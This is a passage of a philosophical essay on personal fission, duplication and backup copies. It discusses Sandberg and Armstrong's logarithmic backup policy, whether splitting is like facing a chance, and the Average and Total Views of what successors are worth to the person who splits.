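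Sandberg and Armstrong show that far slower growth will do. Let the number of copies be log_a t, the power of *a* that equals t. (This *a* is the base of a logarithm and has nothing to do with the messenger's weight on the woman outside.) The risk in year t is then:

μ^(log_a t) = t^(log_a μ)

The sum of these risks is finite if the exponent on the right is less than −1, which is true whenever 1 < *a* < 1/μ.

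A smaller base means faster growth, so the condition sets a minimum speed. When μ is 0.1, *a* must be less than 10. With a base of exactly 10, the group gains one copy each time its age grows tenfold. There are ten times as many years from 100 to 1,000 as from 10 to 100, but the extra copy makes each of them ten times safer, so the total risk is about the same in both stretches. The same is true of every later stretch, so the sum has no limit. If the group instead gains two copies per tenfold increase (a base of about 3.16), each increase makes a year a hundred times safer. Every stretch then carries about a tenth of the risk of the one before, and the sum is finite.

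This requires few copies. A group that starts with one copy and adds two for each tenfold increase in age has three copies in year 10, five in year 100, seven in year 1,000 and thirteen in year one million. The first copy has to be added separately because the logarithm of 1 is zero, but Sandberg and Armstrong note that adding a fixed number does not affect the result. The group's chance of surviving for ever is about 84% if we allow fractions of a copy between these years, and rounding up to whole copies can only improve it.

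This schedule does well because its early risks are small. The condition on *a* guarantees only that the chance of survival is above zero, which could mean one in a billion. A person who begins with a single copy and a 90% yearly risk cannot have more than a 10% chance of living for ever, however fast the copies multiply later. There is also no slowest schedule that works, because delaying the next copy by another year lowers the chance of survival without bringing it to zero.

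### Copies that share some of their risks

Sandberg and Armstrong then relax the assumption of independence. In their simplest example, a fraction of the copies always live or die together, and the rest face independent risks. The linked copies count as one copy for safety. A group of twelve with half its copies linked is therefore as safe as seven independent copies, and so is a group of sixty with nine tenths linked. The group needs to be larger by a constant factor, but logarithmic growth is still enough.

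If the links are stronger, matching the protection of a given number of independent copies might require the square of that number. The group would then need to grow only like the square of the logarithm of time, which is still extremely slow. The required growth becomes substantial only if the number of copies needed rises exponentially with the number of independent copies that would give the same protection. In that case, the group must grow in proportion to time. This all assumes that enough copies can bring the danger to the whole group as close to zero as one likes.

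That assumption fails if a common-mode risk, which affects all copies identically, never diminishes. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each year of a disaster that kills every copy at once. With three copies, the total yearly risk is about two in a thousand, half from the disaster and half from separate accidents. A fourth copy reduces the total to about 1.1 in a thousand and a fifth to about 1.01, after which more copies barely help. Any number of copies has at most a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, the same as three copies would have without the shared disaster.

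Some of these risks come from the copying system itself, which may fail to detect that a copy has perished or may replace it with a defective one. Sandberg and Armstrong propose several independent systems for managing the copies, with a further system to replace any that break. Since the managers can also fail by accident, their number should grow logarithmically too, and the whole arrangement would resemble a slowly growing tree. This doesn't protect against disasters from outside, however, and Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks to be the main danger in practice.

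Physics also limits the number of copies. Because copies need matter and cannot spread faster than light, their number can grow at most with the cube of time. This is far faster than the logarithmic growth needed, but the expansion of the universe will eventually put distant galaxies out of reach. The number of copies must then stop growing, which brings back the problem of a fixed number. Matter may also become too unstable to store information. Sandberg and Armstrong settle for the more modest claim that a sensible backup policy might give a good chance of survival for the foreseeable future without enormous resources.

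### Whose survival?

The 84% in the example is the chance that there will always be at least one copy. Each particular copy still faces a 10% risk every year, lives for ten years on average, and has about a 0.5% chance of lasting for fifty. The backups provide a replacement when a copy perishes, without making any individual body safer.

This is enough for an impersonal goal. Sandberg and Armstrong apply their argument to information and other valuable structures as well as to people. A librarian who wants a poem to survive has no reason to care which copy does. A person who accepts Parfit's view of what matters in survival may feel almost as relaxed about her own future. Someone who cares only about her present body gains nothing from the policy, except perhaps the company of people who remember being her.

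Even someone who is happy to live on through a copy may lose something each time one dies. The replacement is made from a surviving copy, so whatever the dead one had learned, enjoyed or promised since the two parted is lost unless she passed it on. Larger groups also have more of these losses. If each copy has a 10% risk of dying each year, a group of three loses one about every three years, and a group of thirteen loses an average of 1.3 a year. Someone who wants the line to continue will consider the larger group much safer, but someone who wants no copy ever to die has a weakest-link goal, and each additional copy makes her more likely to fail.

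## Is being split the same as facing a chance?

Floods, patrols and frayed wires are ordinary sources of chance because nobody knows beforehand how they will turn out. But with a perfect lever, the messenger knows that one woman will be outside and one will be in the hole. Stuart Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to say that pulling the lever gives her a 50% chance of getting out, whereas the philosopher Paul Tappenden argues that a self-interested person who is about to split should bet as if it did.

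### The lever and the independence axiom

A reader of *Duplication versus probability* complained that nobody had ever claimed duplication was exactly the same as probability. Armstrong replied that if the two were the same, a messenger who pulled the lever to deliver her message would violate the independence axiom. He named the axiom but didn't spell out the argument.

Independence is one of the rules behind expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers A to B and is offered two gambles. The first gives her A with some probability and otherwise a third thing, C. The second gives her B with the same probability and otherwise C. Independence requires her to prefer the first gamble, whatever C is, because the gambles differ only in whether they offer A or B.

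Let A be the outcome where there is just one messenger and she is outside the hole, and let B be the same except that she is inside it. The messenger prefers A to B. If C is also A, independence implies that a sure A is better than an even chance of A or B. If C is B, it implies that the even chance is better than a sure B. So the even chance ranks strictly between the two certainties.

If pulling the lever amounts to an even chance of being outside or inside, independence requires the messenger to rank it strictly between the two. But a messenger who cares only about the message ranks pulling it equal to being outside for certain, since the general hears the news either way. So either she violates independence or pulling the lever is not an even chance.

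Some decision theorists reject independence because many people's choices between risky options violate it. That wouldn't explain this case, though, because the messenger's attitude to risk isn't unusual. The climb really is a 50-50 gamble, and she values it halfway between success and failure. She seems to violate the axiom only when somebody describes the lever as a gamble too.

If we instead treat "one woman above and one below" as a single outcome, the violation disappears. The lever then leads to this outcome for certain, and independence doesn't limit how the messenger ranks it against being alone outside or alone inside.

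If any redescription of outcomes were allowed, the axioms would rule out nothing. A gambler could excuse any inconsistency by claiming that ten pounds from a brave bet is a different outcome from ten pounds from a timid one. But the messenger is relying on a difference that other people could observe, since there are two women after she pulls the lever.

The table compares the lever with a real even chance, using the earlier values of 100 for the message, 40 for being outside and −20 for being in the hole.

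| What the messenger cares about | Alone outside | Alone inside | Even chance of either | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the message | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Only her successors' comfort, half weight for each | 40 | −20 | 10 | 10 |
| Only her successors' comfort, full weight for each | 40 | −20 | 10 | 20 |
| The message and comfort, half weight for each | 140 | −20 | 60 | 110 |

The last two columns match only for the messenger who has no message to deliver and gives each of her successors half weight. If the lever were an even chance, they would match in every row. This messenger's values make her one of the selfish agents for whom Armstrong accepts that the two prospects are equally good. His argument shows that a split need not be worth the same as a chance, but it gives her no reason to change her mind.

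### What the successors remember

The reader who had complained was not satisfied and pointed out that duplication can still resemble probability. Suppose that whenever you seem to pick one of several equally likely things at random, you actually split into several people, one for each possible result. If this happens often enough, almost all your successors will have seen a series of results that looks random.

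Ten rounds of splitting in two, for example, turn one person into 1,024. Only one of them remembers waking up outside all ten times, while 672 remember doing so four, five or six times. After a hundred rounds, about 96% of the successors remember waking up outside between 40 and 60 times.

In *Asymmetric personal identity*, Sider (2018) imagines a veteran who has often entered a chamber that divides people in two, with one successor waking in a red room and the other in a blue one. She remembers waking in a red room about half the time, and knows that other veterans do too. Sider thinks that in her place he would expect to wake in a recovery room and would regard red as 50% likely. He claims only that this attitude is permissible. The veteran could also take an objective view, on which nothing is uncertain because somebody will wake in each room.

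These memories don't undermine Armstrong's argument. Suppose the veteran receives a new letter for the general before each split, and whichever successor wakes in the red room delivers it. Every letter then reaches the general. If she never split, and a coin decided which room she woke in, only about half would. Yet a typical veteran would remember delivering about half her letters in either case.

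### A bet in a dark room

Tappenden (2008), in *Sider's stage theory and expectancy prior to personal fission*, considers what a person should do before a split. The paper starts from Sider's earlier view that a person at any moment is a brief stage in a longer history, and that she will be whichever later stages are related to her in the right way. Someone about to split has two such stages at the same future time, so she will wake in one room and she will wake in the other, although no single person will wake in both.

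In Tappenden's thought experiment, Stagio accepts this theory and is about to enter a machine that will divide his body as an amoeba divides. One successor will wake in a green room and the other in a blue one. Tappenden thinks that if Stagio learns somebody will torture the man in the blue room, he should be as worried as if a coin toss would determine whether he was tortured. Tappenden supports this with an argument about betting.

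Suppose both men wake with the lights off, knowing exactly how the machine works. Neither has any reason to think he is in one room rather than the other, so each thinks he has an even chance of being in the green room. Someone then offers each of them a bet that costs one dollar and pays three dollars if his room is green and nothing if it is blue. The average return is 0.5 × $3 = $1.50, so each should accept.

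Now suppose Stagio has to pay the stake before he splits. He knows that both men, lying in the dark, would regret it if he hadn't paid, which seems a good reason to pay.

Finally, suppose the lights will be on. The man in the blue room will see at once that he has lost. He'll be disappointed, but he will know that he would have taken the bet in the dark, and a gambler who loses a good bet has no reason to regret making it. Tappenden concludes that Stagio should pay in this case too, and should bet just as he would on a fair coin. Stagio can be sure both that he will lose and that he will win. Tappenden calls this state of mind "paraprobabilistic expectancy", after the idea of parallel lives.

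Tappenden gives each successor a bank account with as much money as Stagio had. He presents this as fair to Stagio, but the argument also depends on it. With duplicate accounts, a dollar paid before the split leaves each successor a dollar poorer, just as if each had paid in the dark. If they had to share the old account, each would lose only fifty cents. A bet that returned $1.50 on green would then be attractive before the split, although a successor staking a whole dollar in the dark should refuse it.

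### Why should Stagio care about later regrets?

The idea of a person who has split but hasn't yet looked comes from the physicist Lev Vaidman, who used it in 1998 to make sense of probability in quantum branching. Vaidman (2025), in *Probability of self-location in the framework of the many-worlds interpretation*, acknowledges that such probabilities have created multiple controversies. The philosopher David Albert objected that the person's uncertainty about which branch they are in is avoidable and comes too late to guide a decision made before the split. Tappenden (2019), in *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate*, replies that the possibility of this uncertainty is enough, and that the possibility can't be avoided.

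Tappenden supports this with a comparison to dice. You would bet the same way before a roll with your eyes open as after it with your eyes closed. In *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019), he adds that if you could only bet before the roll, you would have reason to bet then just to avoid the regret you might feel while your eyes were closed. He thinks avoiding possible regret is as good a reason to act as seeking possible gain.

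But when you roll dice, you want the same thing before and after, so the later regret reflects a reason you already had. A split can change what people want. Before the split, the egoist in the comment on Wei Dai's essay hopes that one of his successors will give two units of pleasure to the other instead of keeping one unit for himself. That successor would regret being forced to be generous, but his regret gives the egoist no reason not to force him, because it comes from a selfishness that the egoist doesn't yet share.

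Tappenden's argument avoids this problem by keeping the successors in the dark, so they lack the knowledge that would set them against each other. If neither knew which of them had the choice, each would prefer an even chance of two units to an even chance of one, and both would agree with the earlier egoist.

Tappenden compares his reasoning to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which roughly requires people to align their present beliefs with those they expect to have later. Philosophers have disputed whether that principle always holds, but Tappenden (2008), in *Identity and uncertainty in Everett's multiverse*, maintains that he needs only an argument about the particular case, not a general principle. This is reasonable as long as the people in the dark still want what the person before the split wanted.

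### Darkness that nobody experiences

It is harder to accept that the darkness can be merely imaginary. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) suggests that anticipating uncertainty is arguably a way of being uncertain already. That might help Stagio if his successors will really wake in the dark, but if the lights will be on, he has no uncertainty to anticipate.

We don't usually decide by asking what we would do if we knew less. A card player who has seen her opponent's hand shouldn't bet as if she hadn't. Similarly, the man in the blue room might complain that Stagio knew somebody would wake up there and lose.

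Tappenden has a good answer available. The card player would be throwing away information that tells her which bet will win. Stagio has no such information, because he knows that one successor will win and the other will lose. The darkness hides from each successor which of the two men he is, but Stagio couldn't have used that fact before the split. So each successor in the dark knows as much as Stagio did about anything that could help Stagio decide.

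Even so, imagining the successors in the dark may only illustrate a concern for both of them that Stagio must already have. Greaves thinks that caring comes first, as in her example of the olives and the chocolate. Tappenden wants to reverse this order, and says that people can care about their successors in a way that guides their bets because those successors could be in the dark. I think Greaves's order is more plausible, because someone who did not care about the man in the blue room would have no reason to spare him regrets, real or imaginary.

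Sider offers support that doesn't depend on darkness. He imagines two regions where people divide often. In the first, people about to divide act on the kind of uncertainty the veteran feels. In the second, they act only on what they believe will objectively happen. Suppose someone will soon become three people, two of whom will wake in a cold room and one in a hot room. In the first region, she treats the cold as two-thirds likely and dresses warmly. In the second, she is certain that she will be cold and certain that she will be hot, so she doesn't know what to wear. Sider expects people in the first region to be more satisfied at the end of their lives, because their habit usually benefits more of their successors.

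People who tried to do the best for their successors as a group would also dress warmly. Sider grants that such people could exist, but sets them aside because he is interested in ordinary self-interested decisions. His comparison shows that treating a split like a chance can work well, but not that it is the only approach that would.

### Must the successors count equally?

The men in the dark think green and blue are equally likely because their situations are symmetrical. Sider also finds equal weights intuitively right, but notes they still need justification. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2014) argue that we should resist the temptation to weight branches equally in the quantum case.

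Even if it is right to hold equal beliefs in the dark, it doesn't follow that you should have equal concern beforehand. Stagio's body divides evenly, whereas the lever makes a replica. *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming* defends the view that it is rational to anticipate the experiences of someone who results from your fission, because you become that person, but not those of a replica, because you don't become the replica.

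Suppose a messenger who holds this view can bet a dollar before she pulls the lever, and the bet pays three dollars to the woman outside. With their eyes closed, both women would think they had an even chance of being outside, and both would wish the messenger had bet. But the messenger expects to have only the experiences of the woman below, who is certain to lose. She should keep her dollar unless she wants to give money to a stranger. The argument works for Stagio because he already regards both men as people he will be.

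### Splits in stages

Tappenden holds that if there are N successors, each should think in the dark that he has a 1/N chance of being any particular one. Tappenden compares a three-way split with a two-way split after which one of the sleepers divides again before waking. He sees no difference between them for a bettor, since three people wake up in both cases.

Suppose the sleeper bound for a blue room divides again, so that one man wakes in a green room and two wake in blue rooms. If we count the men, the chance of green is one in three. If we follow the splits in order, the chance of green is one in two, because the second split divides only the blue half. A $1 bet that returns $2.50 on green would return about 83 cents on average by counting and $1.25 by following the splits, so it would be worth taking only by the second method.

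The successors' memories support setting the odds by counting successors. After many rounds of this procedure, a typical successor would remember waking in a green room in about a third of them. Tappenden can also point out that nobody is awake between the splits to accept any other odds.

But if the darkness can be imaginary, we can imagine it at any time. If the two sleepers had woken in the dark between the splits, each would have given green an even chance and wanted the $2.50 bet. After the second split, three men in the dark would each give green one chance in three and wish that Stagio had refused the bet. Stagio can't please both groups, so he needs a further rule about when to imagine the darkness.

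Ordinary chances don't behave like this. If you toss a coin without looking at it, and then toss a second coin only if the first landed tails, the chance that the first landed heads is still a half. *The Anthropic Trilemma* uses the example of a lottery to argue that, if we count copies in stages, we have to give up the rule that the probability of two things both happening is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. In Stagio's case, the chance of green after the first split is a half, and a man bound for the green room is certain to stay bound for it, but the chance of waking there is only a third.

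Armstrong makes the problem more extreme with a lever that creates one copy and then, five seconds later, a million more. If the women keep their eyes closed and judge their odds by counting copies, each first thinks she has an even chance of being below and later thinks the chance is about one in a million, although she has seen nothing new. Armstrong thinks such puzzles are a problem for any theory of the probability of being one copy rather than another.

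One of his readers replied that every copy could guess "above" throughout. Half the guesses would be wrong in the first five seconds, and only about one in a million after that, so if someone paid for correct guesses, almost every copy would be paid. This policy is sensible whether or not the copies have probabilities for where they are. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, similarly argues that betting odds can differ from degrees of belief when someone may occupy more than one position in the world, and that the odds should guide action. Stagio could then decide by counting winners and losers, without settling what each man should believe when he wakes.

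### A weaker conclusion

Tappenden later softened his claim. In the 2008 draft, he argued that a person about to split ought to bet exactly as in an equivalent game of chance. *Philosophical Studies* published a revised version, *Expectancy and rational action prior to personal fission*, in 2011. In the abstract of the accepted manuscript, Tappenden (2010) claims that "with some qualification", which he doesn't specify there, the person can reasonably act as if facing alternative outcomes with precise probabilities. By claiming that this is reasonable rather than required, he comes closer to Sider, who also claims only that uncertainty before a split is permissible.

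The weaker claim is easier to defend, because the bet can't establish everything the draft needs. Stagio will have two successors whether he bets or not, so the bet doesn't require him to compare having two successors with having one. He does have to make that comparison when he chooses between the machine and a coin toss. If torture is worth −100 to a successor and freedom is worth 10, a coin toss that decides Stagio's fate is worth −45. With half weights, the machine is also worth −45, but with full weights it is worth −90, and Stagio should much prefer the coin. Yet he would take the three-dollar bet with either set of weights. To equate the machine with the coin, he also has to average over his successors. Philosophers call this rule the Prudential Average View, and some reject it.

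### Applying both arguments to the messenger

Armstrong's argument is about a messenger with an impersonal goal, while Tappenden's is about a gambler who wants money for himself. Applying Tappenden's method to the messenger gives the same answer as Armstrong's. Suppose the messenger pulls the lever and the two women who result keep their eyes closed. Neither knows whether she is outside, but both know that one of them is and that the general will hear the news, so neither would wish that the messenger had instead tried a climb with a 50% chance of success.

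Tappenden himself draws a similar distinction between what a woman about to split should expect to experience and how confident she can be that something she cares about will get done. If she cares about finishing a book, she can be at least as confident that someone will write it as she would be without the split.

A messenger can care about both the message and her own comfort. With her eyes closed, each woman is certain that the message will arrive and thinks she has an even chance of being outside. Using the earlier numbers, the lever is worth 100 + 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 110, the same as with half weights. She can accept Armstrong's conclusion about the message, which she treats as a certainty, and Tappenden's about her own comfort, which she treats as a gamble.

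Armstrong and Tappenden still disagree about what the women can sensibly think while their eyes are closed. Tappenden's argument requires that each woman can wonder where she is and assign a probability to an answer. Armstrong holds that two copies with the same thoughts and evidence are, for all practical purposes, one agent, and that it makes no sense to ask beforehand which of them one will be.

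This need not affect how they bet. If Stagio's successors are one agent while the lights are off, that agent must accept the bet for both men or refuse it for both. Accepting costs two dollars in total and brings in three. It is profitable if green pays more than two dollars. A man who thinks he has an even chance of being in the green room should accept on the same terms.

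## What a second successor is worth to the person who splits

The difference between half and full weights matters when someone can choose how many successors to have. Suppose surgeons could give you either one successor or two, each with a good life. Does the second add to the outcome's prudential value, meaning how good the outcome is for you?

*Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?* (Gustafsson and Kosonen 2022) discusses two rules for valuing a split. Under the Prudential Average View, splitting is worth as much to you as a lottery that gives you an equal chance of becoming each of your successors. If Lefty would live for 40 good years and Righty for 20, the split is worth 30 good years. Under the Prudential Total View, we add up the successors' well-being, so the same split is worth 60. A messenger who gives each woman half weight follows the Average View, and one who gives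 each full weight follows the Total View.

The Average View is attractive because it counts a split into two people with equally good lives as neither a gain nor a loss. Tappenden needed something like it to equate a split with a coin toss. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that the view is false, though they find it compelling at first glance.

### Forty years, or forty and twenty

In the example, an operation produces Lefty and Righty, and every year of life after it is equally good, whoever lives it. The table shows five ways the operations could go and what each is worth to you in years. The last column uses a third rule, under which a second good successor adds nothing to the value of the first.

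| Outcome | Lefty lives | Righty lives | Average View | Total View | Only the longer life counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Failure | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half Success | – | 20 years | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Single Success | 40 years | – | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One-and-a-Half Success | 40 years | 20 years | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Double Success | 40 years | 40 years | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Single Success is better for you than Double Failure, since you plausibly survive as Lefty instead of dying. Half Success is better than Double Failure for the same reason. So it is good for you to have Lefty as a successor for 40 years, and also good to have Righty as one for 20.

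In One-and-a-Half Success, you are related to Lefty just as you were in Single Success and to Righty just as you were in Half Success. Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that this outcome contains everything that was good for you in Single Success and something else that is good, so it must be at least as good. The Average View already fails here, because it ranks One-and-a-Half Success ten years below Single Success.

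Someone who thinks one good successor is enough could still agree with Gustafsson and Kosonen, since "at least as good" allows the two outcomes to be equal. They therefore compare One-and-a-Half Success with Double Success, which differs only in that Righty lives twice as long. The longer life is better for Righty, and you stand to Righty in the relation that matters, so they argue that it is better for you too. It follows that Double Success is better for you than Single Success. If everyone involved has a good life, dividing is better for you than carrying on as one person.

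The argument's key premise is that the relation that matters is intrinsic, meaning that its value to you depends only on you, your successor and what the relation between you is like. Parfit used this premise to argue that a double success could not be a failure, and so that division is not as bad as death. Gustafsson and Kosonen go further and use it to argue that division is better than ordinary survival. Anyone who highly values being the only person to continue her life will reject the premise and therefore both conclusions.

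The premise isn't enough by itself. A defender of the Average View could accept that your relation to Lefty is always worth 40 and your relation to Righty always worth 20, whoever else exists, and still hold that the two together are worth 30. To rule this out, we also have to assume that adding something good never makes the whole worse. That isn't true of everything, since a good extra scene can spoil a film. But the defender would have to explain why Righty's 20 good years, which would have been reason enough for the operation if Lefty's transplant had failed, leave you worse off when Lefty's transplant succeeds.

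### Many successors with poor lives

If more successors are better, a large number of them might make up for poor lives. Gustafsson and Kosonen consider this objection as the Prudential Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit's original Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. In the prudential version, you would do better to have enough successors with barely tolerable lives than a single successor with an excellent one.

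On the Total View, if an excellent life is worth 100 and a poor one is worth 1, then 101 successors with poor lives are better for you than one with an excellent life. The philosopher Nils Holtug describes a variant in which the successors all have splendid lives but are only very faintly connected to you, and enough of them are worth more to you than one successor who is strongly connected.

Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that their argument doesn't require adding up the successors' values. They claim that each successor has a fixed value for you, regardless of who else exists, but they leave open how these values combine. G. E. Moore held that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. One could think, for instance, that some very good lives are better than any number of mediocre ones. That view would avoid the Prudential Repugnant Conclusion and still make Double Success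 better than Single Success.

This reply implies that if we lower the quality of life in tiny steps from excellent to mediocre, there must be some step where no increase in numbers can make up for a tiny loss of quality, which is hard to believe. The appeal to Moore also helps the defender of the Average View, who likewise denies that the whole is the sum of its parts. Gustafsson and Kosonen also reply that the conclusion may be true even though it is counterintuitive. They note that their result makes it more attractive to become a digital person, who could split easily and often, and that on the Total View an explosion of such splits would be extremely good for the person who started it.

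### When a successor's life is bad

This argument assumes that every successor has a good life, so it doesn't settle how much pulling the lever is worth when that leaves one woman in a hole. It doesn't apply if we value life in the hole at −20. If we value it at 10, the argument supports the earlier verdict, which seemed odd, that a messenger who regards the duplicate as a full successor should pull the lever even if she could simply walk out.

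The right number depends on the woman's whole future, not just her afternoon. If the duplicate comes back with a rope that evening, the woman below will have had a few miserable hours at the start of what may be a long and happy life. If nobody ever comes, she will spend the rest of her life thirsty and in the dark.

Ross (2014), in *Divided we fall*, considers successors whose lives are certain to be bad. As Noonan presents the case, a man who has known nothing but torture must choose between two operations. In Single Torture, surgeons keep the left half of his brain and replace the right half with a duplicate, and the person who wakes up suffers ten more years of torture. In Double Torture, they divide him into two successors, Lefty and Righty. Lefty suffers ten years of torture and Righty suffers nine. Ross thinks the man clearly has no important reason to prefer Double Torture, and Noonan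 agrees.

The Average View implies that Double Torture is better than Single Torture for the man who splits. If each year of torture is worth −1, Single Torture is worth −10 and Double Torture −9.5, because Righty's slightly shorter torture improves the average. The Total View gives −10 and −19, which is much easier to believe. This is stronger evidence against the Average View than the good-lives case, because hardly anyone will think that a second torture victim makes the prospect better for the man who splits. People who value uniqueness have no reason to think so either.

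Gustafsson and Kosonen report that Ross proposes a counterpart to their own principle, that adding a successor with a bad life does not make an outcome better for you. Leaving the message aside, if life outside is worth 40 and life in the hole −20, a messenger who accepts both principles should value the lever at no less than −20, because it adds a woman with a good life to the outcome where she is alone in the hole, and at no more than 40, because it adds a woman with a bad life to the outcome where she is alone outside.

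Half weights give 10 and full weights give 20, and both lie within the limits, so the case against averaging as a general rule doesn't show that half weights are wrong for this lever. If we put the message back, at a value of 100, the lever is worth between 80 and 140, and the break-even probability is between 0.625 and 1. The messenger therefore should not try a climb with a 50% chance of success. If she is only thirsty, the break-even probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so she can't use the principles to decide.

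Adding up the successors' gains and losses also ignores who receives the compensation. Suppose an hour of pain would cure you of a fatal disease, and a drug would make you forget the hour. Most people would accept. Now suppose surgeons divide you instead, and Righty has the hour of pain and then dies while Lefty lives on in good health. The total is the same, and in both cases the person who lives on has no memory of the pain. But Righty suffers for a benefit that only Lefty enjoys, and someone who would happily take the drug might refuse the division.

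### Two people all along

Ross also uses his cases to argue against theories of personal identity. Suppose a person survives only if he has a single successor. In Double Torture, the man would then cease to exist and two new people would suffer, so a purely selfish man could escape his ten years of suffering by choosing the operation with more victims. Followers of Parfit take the absurdity of this plan as evidence that our own continued existence is not what we care about most.

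On Lewis's view, which philosophers also call multiple occupancy or cohabitation, two people shared the body all along. The escape fails on this view too, but for a different reason. Nobody ceases to exist, and everyone who was there before the operation suffers after it.

Ross argues against this view by adding a coin toss to both cases. In the new Single Torture, the toss determines which half of the brain the surgeons keep, and the one person who wakes up suffers for ten years either way. In the new Double Torture, it determines whether Lefty suffers for ten years and Righty for nine, or the reverse. Whichever of them the man in the original body is, he has an even chance of nine or ten years of torture after the double operation. That is an expected 9.5 years, compared with ten after the single one. So if he cares about his own future, Ross argues, he has an important reason to choose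 the double operation after all.

Noonan answers that there is no such man. If the surgeons are going to divide the brain, two people are lying on the table, and neither can yet single himself out as "I". Each knows that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine. Each can wonder whether the owner of the left half will suffer longer, but neither can wonder whether he himself will, so neither expects 9.5 years. Noonan compares them to someone who speaks of "the surviving sons of Katie Elder" without knowing whether there is one son or several. If the surgeons are not going to divide the brain, there is only one man on the table, but he doesn't know that, so he can't knowingly think "I" either.

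This answers Ross, but it also removes a reason for averaging. The Average View treats a split as a lottery over which successor you will become, and on Noonan's account nobody can wonder beforehand how that lottery will turn out.

Ross also argues from what people think after the split. Suppose Lefty suffers for nine years and Righty for ten, but the surgeons could have kept only the right half, leaving one person to suffer for ten. On Noonan's view, Lefty can say after the split that he would otherwise have suffered for ten years, so he has a selfish reason to be glad of the division. Ross objects that the division merely adds nine years of torture to the world, which nobody should count in its favour. Noonan thinks God may see it that way, but that for Lefty nine years are better than ten. Noonan seems to be right, since self-interest often leads people to prefer an outcome that is worse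 overall.

Other critics doubt the shared view preserves ordinary concern for oneself. Roache (2010), in *Fission, cohabitation, and the concern for future survival*, recounts Parfit's objection about a split after which one of the two people dies at once. Before the split they shared a single wish to survive, yet the wish comes true for only one of them. Lewis suggested that the shared wish should be "Let at least one of us survive". Sider noted that a person's wish to survive can then come true because of what happens to somebody else. Eugene Mills avoids this by supposing the two people have separate but exactly similar streams of consciousness before they part, so each can wish for his own survival.

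Roache adds that two people share the body now only if a split is coming, so if they exist at all, neither can die before it. Ordinary people have no such guarantee. She compares the sharers to someone whom God has promised to keep alive until Thursday and who has to play Russian roulette on Friday. He would be delighted to hear that the game had been moved to Wednesday, whereas an ordinary person would be horrified. Roache concludes that we can learn little from the sharers' survival about what matters to ordinary people. She grants that Lewis's followers can reply that without the split, both sharers would still have existed, as one and the same person. But this reply relies on Lewis's controversial theory of what it means for something to have happened otherwise.

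If the messenger is going to pull the lever, two women are already in the hole, and their choice between the lever and the climb depends on what they mean by hoping that "we" get out. If they want at least one of them to get out, pulling the lever is certain to work. If they want all of them to get out, it is certain to fail, and only the climb offers any hope.

### A healthy man who chooses to split

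Parfit's patient has little to lose by dividing, because his body is already dying. Raymond Martin, who helped trace fission examples back to the eighteenth century, imagined someone with much more to lose. John is twenty, handsome and healthy, and can look forward to a long and happy life without the operation. Tomorrow morning surgeons will nevertheless divide his brain into halves that can each support his whole psychology. John knows he will never be in better condition for the procedure, which Martin calls fission rejuvenation, and he worries that he has already waited too long.

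Martin uses the case to argue that many people do not care most about identity and have no reason to. He thinks what matters to people in survival is a factual question that only evidence about their concerns could answer. A healthy man's willingness to divide is better evidence than a dying man's, since a dying man may just be settling for the best he can get.

How good the outcome must be for John to accept the operation depends on how he counts his successors. Suppose he would live for 60 more good years without it. If it gave each successor 50 years, he should accept on the Total View, because the sum is 100, but refuse on the Average View. If one successor lived for 90 years and the other died on waking, he should still accept on the Total View. On the Average View, the operation would be equivalent to an even chance of 90 years or immediate death, which is worth 45 years, so he should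 refuse. If both successors lived for 90 years, he should accept on either view.

We would learn very little about how much a second successor is worth from an offer as generous as the last one, because John might think that one youthful successor justified the operation and regard the other as a side effect. Savage (2019), in *What Matters in Survival*, counts Martin himself among those who doubt that a division preserves what matters when it produces two equally independent people at the same time.

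### What a split might leave out

Savage also lists Ernest Sosa, Peter Unger, Christine Korsgaard, Jennifer Whiting and Carol Rovane among the philosophers who find it counterintuitive that a split preserves what matters. In *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario*, Munoz Corcuera (2024) advises defenders of the importance of identity to reject Parfit's premise that both successors, Lefty and Righty, have what matters.

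Someone can think that identity does not matter and still hold that a person must have only one successor at a time. Savage calls this view "Parfitian singularism". Identity is all-or-nothing, while psychological connections come in degrees, which gives the singularist a reason to give up identity without relying on fission. The demand for a single successor then comes from how people identify with someone in the future. They may be able to do so only if there is just one person to identify with, whether or not that person is strictly identical to them.

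Savage's own theory partly specifies this demand. Suppose you entered Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you liked for as long as you lived. Your psychology would continue unbroken, but many people would feel that they had lost what they wanted from survival. Savage suggests that they want to continue their "life trajectory", the path they take through the world as they interact with it. Savage argues that a split doesn't preserve this trajectory.

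The dissenters' best argument is that much of what people want from the future is something only one person can have. Lefty and Righty will both remember the same marriage, job and half-built house, and both will want to go home. A double success could well be a partial failure, because each successor gets in the way of the life the other expected. Yet the surgeons could send Righty to the other side of the world under a new name, with no wish to return. Lefty's life would then go on exactly as it would have if only Lefty had survived. A dissenter who still thinks that Lefty lacks what matters must value uniqueness itself very highly.

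Unger's less drastic view, quoted in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, is that fission contains much of what matters in survival but not all of it, because the original person does not survive. The philosopher Mark Johnston likewise thinks that our concern is for identity, and that we should extend it to cases like fission where identity partly holds. He also claims that fission has no implications for what we should value in the actual world, though *Johnston on fission* (2004) rejects his reasons for this.

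A split can still be a good choice if it preserves only part of what matters. Suppose each successor counts for 60% of what a sole successor would. Double Success is then worth 24 + 24 = 48 years, more than the 40 of Single Success. At 40% it is worth only 32, and you would have reason to hope that one transplant fails. The two outcomes are equal at exactly 50%. Someone could therefore give each successor half weight without considering lotteries at all, because she believed that each would preserve only half of what matters.

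### Becoming someone and being replaced

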